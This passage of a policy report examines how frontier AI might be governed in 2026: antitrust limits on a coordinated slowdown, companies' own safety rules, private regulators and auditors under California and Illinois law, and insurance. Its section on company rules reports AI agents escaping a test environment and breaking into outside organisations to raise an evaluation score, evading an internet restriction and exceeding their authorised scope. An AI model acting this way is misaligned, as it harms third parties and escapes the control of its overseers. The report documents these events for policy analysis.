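Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical warnings about cyberattacks. The policy statement does not settle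 whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The companies have had little general guidance either. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI says it needs no waiver for its current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those talks appear to concern safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about threats such as loss of control or attempts by Chinese companies to take data, which would not obviously cover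 an agreement on the pace of AI development. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* (Asianet Newsable) says that legislators had added this narrower exemption to the annual defence bill.

Four subscribers to AI services have proposed an antitrust class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives' praise for each other's essays does not necessarily show that they did.

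Congress could avoid the problem by imposing the same waiting period on every American developer, because the developers would then be obeying a law instead of making a pact. This is one reason Amodei wants legislation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that such rules would favour Anthropic and other large companies, because start-ups could not afford to comply. Exempting smaller developers would weaken this objection, but a start-up would still have to pay to comply once it reached the frontier.

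### How company rules worked in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests its staff had set up wrongly.

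In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. A week later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

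| Problem | Who found or reported it | Who chose the response | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported it; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | OpenAI | The effects on Hugging Face, and later METR's investigation |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Traces in the victims' systems |
| Probing of government websites | OpenAI | OpenAI | Traces in the websites' records |
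| Agent evading an internet restriction | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authorised scope | OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether the model went on sale |

In response, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. No government ordered any of these pauses, and shelving a finished product probably cost OpenAI money.

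Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the public learned of it. A company cannot apply its rules to an incident it has not noticed, and outsiders could not have found most of these problems first.

The July break-in also exposed a weakness in rules that focus on release. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of the 1,200 agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. A strict check before release would have come too late. Embedded evaluators might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, which is a good argument for Amodei's first step. However, OpenAI's own staff could have noticed it too.

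Outsiders can check some pauses much more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but only someone with access to a company's computers can tell whether the company has stopped training. When OpenAI announced a pause, its rivals had to trust the company or hope that an employee would reveal a breach. They also had no say in when the pause ended.

Government scrutiny came afterwards. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and the European Commission sent questions in November. Unlike members of the public, both can demand information, but neither stopped an incident while it was happening.

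### Arguments for relying on the companies

Companies can act faster than legislatures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should set voluntary standards now because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. The pauses of 2026 support his argument, since OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks. A new statute would have taken much longer, although a regulator with emergency powers could have been as quick.

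Companies also know more about their models than anyone else does, and their decisions take effect across borders. If OpenAI withholds a model, people in Brazil and Japan cannot buy it, regardless of those countries' laws. But a company controls only its own models, and another developer may release a similar one a few months later.

Amodei hopes good practice will spread through what he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also accelerates the field. Anthropic may therefore be spreading better safeguards while leaving everyone less time to develop them.

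### Conflicts of interest, outsiders and revisions

The companies that write these rules make money by selling the models. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead commercially when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. This commercial interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast its competitors may move, though it does not show that Amodei is insincere.

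Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replies that companies have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. He is right about dangers that customers can see and that would hurt them, but Hugging Face was the victim of somebody else's test, and OpenAI's customers would not necessarily have noticed anything wrong with the products they used. Investors may not always oppose caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period, according to Parekh, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

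Voluntary rules also don't cover companies that refuse them. The White House accord has no Chinese members. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily complained that Amodei's proposal amounted to a club whose founders had written the membership rules before announcing the guest list. As with a pact between two countries, a developer that stayed outside could undo a strict agreement among the rest.

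Finally, a company can change its rules whenever it likes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from the last five months of that period. Frequent revision can be sensible, because rules that nobody updates soon stop fitting the technology. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many revisions, so outsiders can see what it has changed, but they cannot prevent a change. A company has the strongest reason to loosen a rule when the rule would stop it from doing something profitable.

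Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as thezvi notes, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety law. But a law that makes companies keep their promises must still specify which promises count. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law, according to thezvi, and can presumably keep revising its main policy as it sees fit.

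## Private regulators, auditors and insurers under public law

Companies can rewrite their own safety rules but not statutes, so some proposals give private bodies the technical work of regulating AI and leave the final authority with government. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that use parts of this idea.

### How a regulatory market works

The best-known design is in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Both had ties to companies the design would regulate. Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, also listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

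Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but company employees fill most of their committees and voters have no say. The lack of public input mattered little when the Franklin Institute, a private American body, developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented. It is a much bigger problem when a standard determines how much danger the public must accept in return for faster medical research. Hadfield and Clark want governments to make that choice and private regulators to find ways of carrying it out.

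Their market works in five steps:

1. Government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI system may approve.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome.
3. Government requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The regulators compete for customers on price and method.
5. Government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

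A private regulator might write software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. Hadfield and Clark think that governing AI will require such tools and that the public sector is unlikely to build them.

### How competition could reward leniency

In a regulatory market, a developer pays its regulator and can switch to another. One regulator might charge $10 million a year and test each model for three months, while a rival charges $6 million and finishes in a month. If the rival has found a quicker way to catch the same faults, the market is working as intended. But developers have just as much reason to choose the rival if it is cheaper only because it checks less.

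Government can prevent this only if it can tell good regulators from lenient ones. For bank fraud, which is frequent, it could compare the number of cases under each regulator, but AI catastrophes would be too rare for that. If each of a lenient regulator's five clients had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the regulator would still have about a 60% chance of going five years without one. Government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which takes much of the expertise the market was meant to supply.

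American lenders could once choose between federal supervisors in a similar way. The Office of Thrift Supervision was a public agency, but it was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved to its supervision in March 2007 and agreed to sell itself to Bank of America ten months later. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

### Ball's exchange of certification for legal protection

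Ball took much of his 2025 proposal from Hadfield and Clark, but he would reward developers for taking part rather than require them to. A government commission would license several private regulators, and each would publish its own technical standards. A developer that chose to meet a regulator's standards would get a certificate and an audit every year. In return, it would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing its models.

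If a criminal used a certified model to steal $300 million from hospitals, the hospitals could not sue the developer for failing to prevent the misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could still sue the criminal if he could be found. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. They could also replace the protection with a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove.

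The safe harbour would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no customer had misused anything, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose operators do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. He also notes that only about half the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under a federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But an AI developer, unlike a telephone company, can train its product to refuse dangerous requests.

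If a private regulator ignored violations by one developer, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the safe harbour. Anthropic would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that was lax with OpenAI, even if Anthropic's own conduct was good. Ball calls this penalty a "blunt instrument". It may be too blunt to use, because if one regulator had certified all the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

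### Comparing the designs with the new laws

| | Must developers take part? | Who sets the standard? | Effect on lawsuits | Control over the private body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Yes | Government sets outcomes and regulators choose methods | Not the reason to join | A licence that government can withdraw |
| Ball's proposal | No | Private regulators | Protection from claims over users' misuse | A licence that a commission can revoke |
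| California's SB 813 | No | Private bodies propose methods and the state sets criteria for approving the bodies | A court may consider an audit | A designation that the state can end |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, if they are large | The developer, on topics listed in the law | No protection | Rules on competence and independence, but no licence |

A regulatory market gives the public more control than Ball's plan does. Under his plan, private regulators would decide how safe a model must be, the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark want to leave to governments. Ball would also deny the commission broad rulemaking power because he fears political interference. But his plan is easier to start, since nobody has to join it.

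### California's two laws

SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's proposal. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the source of the bill. According to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May the immunity had become a presumption of reasonable care that victims could rebut. A later draft, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced safety standards.

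GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, and develop procedures for removing these organisations. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. They must report to the agency and the legislature every year. The law contains no immunity, presumption or commission.

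No developer has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. If somebody sues a developer, an audit carried out under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates auditors. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law on its AI systems without being on the register. Auditors may not:

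- check work they did themselves;
- negotiate for a job with the company during the audit;
- assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.

Auditors must also disclose anything relevant that they could not examine. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks these rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the requirements by following their profession's standards.

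AB 1405 does not require developers to commission audits. It might not apply to METR's work at Anthropic if METR assesses how dangerous the models are rather than whether Anthropic complies with state law.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires independent audits, unlike the frontier AI laws of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when these developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and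 hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that the auditor get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and describes any material failures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

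The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own framework and does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer could therefore write a weak framework, follow it and pass. Hadfield and Clark similarly criticised the draft EU AI Act for requiring companies to manage risks without specifying how much risk was acceptable.

The Illinois law still makes a company's promises harder to abandon. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

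The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most qualifying events involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in property damage. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

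Only the attorney general can sue for the law's main penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue. The state's emergency management agency can separately fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its identifying statement or correct false information in it. The law gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so a developer that passes an audit can still be sued.

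Leaving Illinois to avoid the audit would be expensive for a developer if other states adopted the same requirement. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market. The federal government is a greater threat to these laws. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues, and Congress could override state laws. Illinois would let developers comply through a federal system if it required equivalent audits and incident reports.

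### Insurance as a form of governance

Insurers can also impose rules on their customers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because each explosion cost it money. An AI insurer could charge a developer less for letting outsiders test its models, require strong protection for model weights, and refuse to pay if the developer had switched off its monitoring. It could also make the developer pay the first $50 million of any claim, so that the developer still has a reason to be careful.

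An insurer loses money when its customer has to pay for harm, so it has a stronger reason than an auditor to find problems. But that reason covers only harm for which the customer is liable. Under Ball's proposal, certified developers would have little liability for users' misuse, so insurers would have little reason to help prevent it.

Liability also works badly when a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. For example, a developer with assets of $2 billion might have a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. The average damage is $200 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the risk costs it an average of $20 million a year. A safety measure that cost $50 million a year and halved the chance of disaster would prevent an average of $100 million in damage a year but save the developer only $10 million.

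The table shows how insurance changes the decision if the insurer sets the premium at the average cost of claims and lowers it when the developer adopts the measure.

| Insurance | Most that developer and insurer could pay | Yearly saving from the measure | Worth $50 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $15 million | No |
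| $20 billion | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The measure is worthwhile to the developer only if the developer buys more than $8 billion of cover. It has no reason to buy that much voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to potential victims. A law would have to require the insurance, and an insurer would have to be willing to sell it.

### Why insurers may be unable to set a price

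A car insurer can calculate premiums from thousands of accidents a year. An insurer of frontier developers might have ten customers and, after ten years, no catastrophes to study. Even if each customer had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those ten years. For a possible loss of $20 billion, the right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $600 million a year per customer. The older records would also be about models no longer in use.

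Losses that happen together are another problem. An insurer might sell $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million. If every business relies on the same model, one flaw could cause all 1,000 claims at once, costing $10 billion. The average annual cost is the same either way, but an insurer that had collected $120 million in premiums could not pay $10 billion in claims.

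The largest losses would exceed any insurer's capital, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. An insurer that limits its cover to $1 billion would pay no more for the end of civilisation than for a $2 billion accident, so it has no financial reason to treat them differently.

Insurers sometimes respond to uncertainty by withdrawing. Ball describes how American liability law caused a panic in the insurance market in the 1980s. Vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and even local governments could not afford cover, and some could not get it at all. Frontier developers in the same position might have to stop work or persuade legislators to drop the insurance requirement.

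Government can make a difficult risk insurable by sharing it. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them contribute to a common fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The law caps the operators' liability at that level and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. A similar scheme for AI would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety, but the public would still bear the worst losses.

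### Capture, expertise and dependence on lawsuits

Private regulators and auditors could come to serve the companies that pay them. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator might have only three as clients and lose a third of its income by failing one. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on results does not solve this, because a developer unhappy with its auditor can hire a different one the next year.

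Ball replies that a government agency would be open to lobbying too. To keep private regulators independent, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the regulators' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. He also expects that philanthropists would be willing to fund private regulators, which would make the regulators less dependent on their clients. The state could go further and choose each developer's auditor. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, and it could collect the cost of audits the same way.

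Delegation could also weaken the state's expertise. If private regulators hire most of the people who understand frontier models, officials may be unable to tell whether those regulators are doing a good job. Defenders reply that supervising a few regulators takes fewer experts than testing every model. But even basic supervision costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate that enrolling auditors and handling complaints about them, under an earlier version of the bill, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That version did not require the state to test models. A government that relies on private regulators therefore still needs some experts of its own, particularly in an emergency.

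Ball's plan also works only if developers fear lawsuits. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects to lose $30 million a year to claims over misuse will probably join, but one that expects to lose only $5 million because courts dismiss most such claims will not. Ball concedes that some developers might decline to join if the safe harbour were reduced to a presumption of reasonable care. California now offers even less than that, so its verification organisations may attract few frontier developers unless customers or insurers demand an audit. Hadfield and Clark avoid this problem by making participation compulsory, but a legislature then has to overcome the industry's opposition.

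### Recognising auditors across borders

Ball argues that private bodies can work across borders more easily than governments. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to obtain licences in each place they operate. One firm could examine an American model and report on it separately under Illinois, British and Japanese law. This would be cheaper if governments had similar requirements. A government with unusual requirements might have to subsidise a private regulator or do the work itself.

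Governments could go further through mutual recognition, with each accepting auditors that the other had licensed. This would not need a treaty, since each legislature could change its own law. California has taken a small step in this direction by telling its agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published safety and transparency documents. It would count developers as complying if they agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements.

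Recognising foreign licences could shift the competition to be lenient from private regulators to governments. If Britain accepted any auditor licensed in Japan, and Japan began to license careless ones, developers could use those auditors to sell in Britain. Britain would need to check Japan's licensing and be ready to stop recognising it.

Private inspectors already work across borders in shipping. Lloyd's Register began in 1760 by grading ships for insurers, and many governments now authorise it and its competitors to certify ships that fly their flags. The shipowner pays the inspector and can switch to another. RINA, an Italian competitor, had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke up off the French coast in 1999, and French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution. These inspectors mostly certify ships against safety rules that governments agreed in treaties, so governments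 that recognised each other's AI auditors without a treaty would still have to write compatible rules.

Mutual recognition would also depend on each government giving foreign auditors access to its AI companies. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models, so even a licensed British auditor could not have tested them. China would have to let outside auditors into companies such as DeepSeek, which raises the same fears about stolen secrets as treaty inspections. Mutual recognition is therefore most likely among governments that already trust each other. It could spare their developers repeated audits, but it would not give the United States or China a reason to limit its own frontier development.
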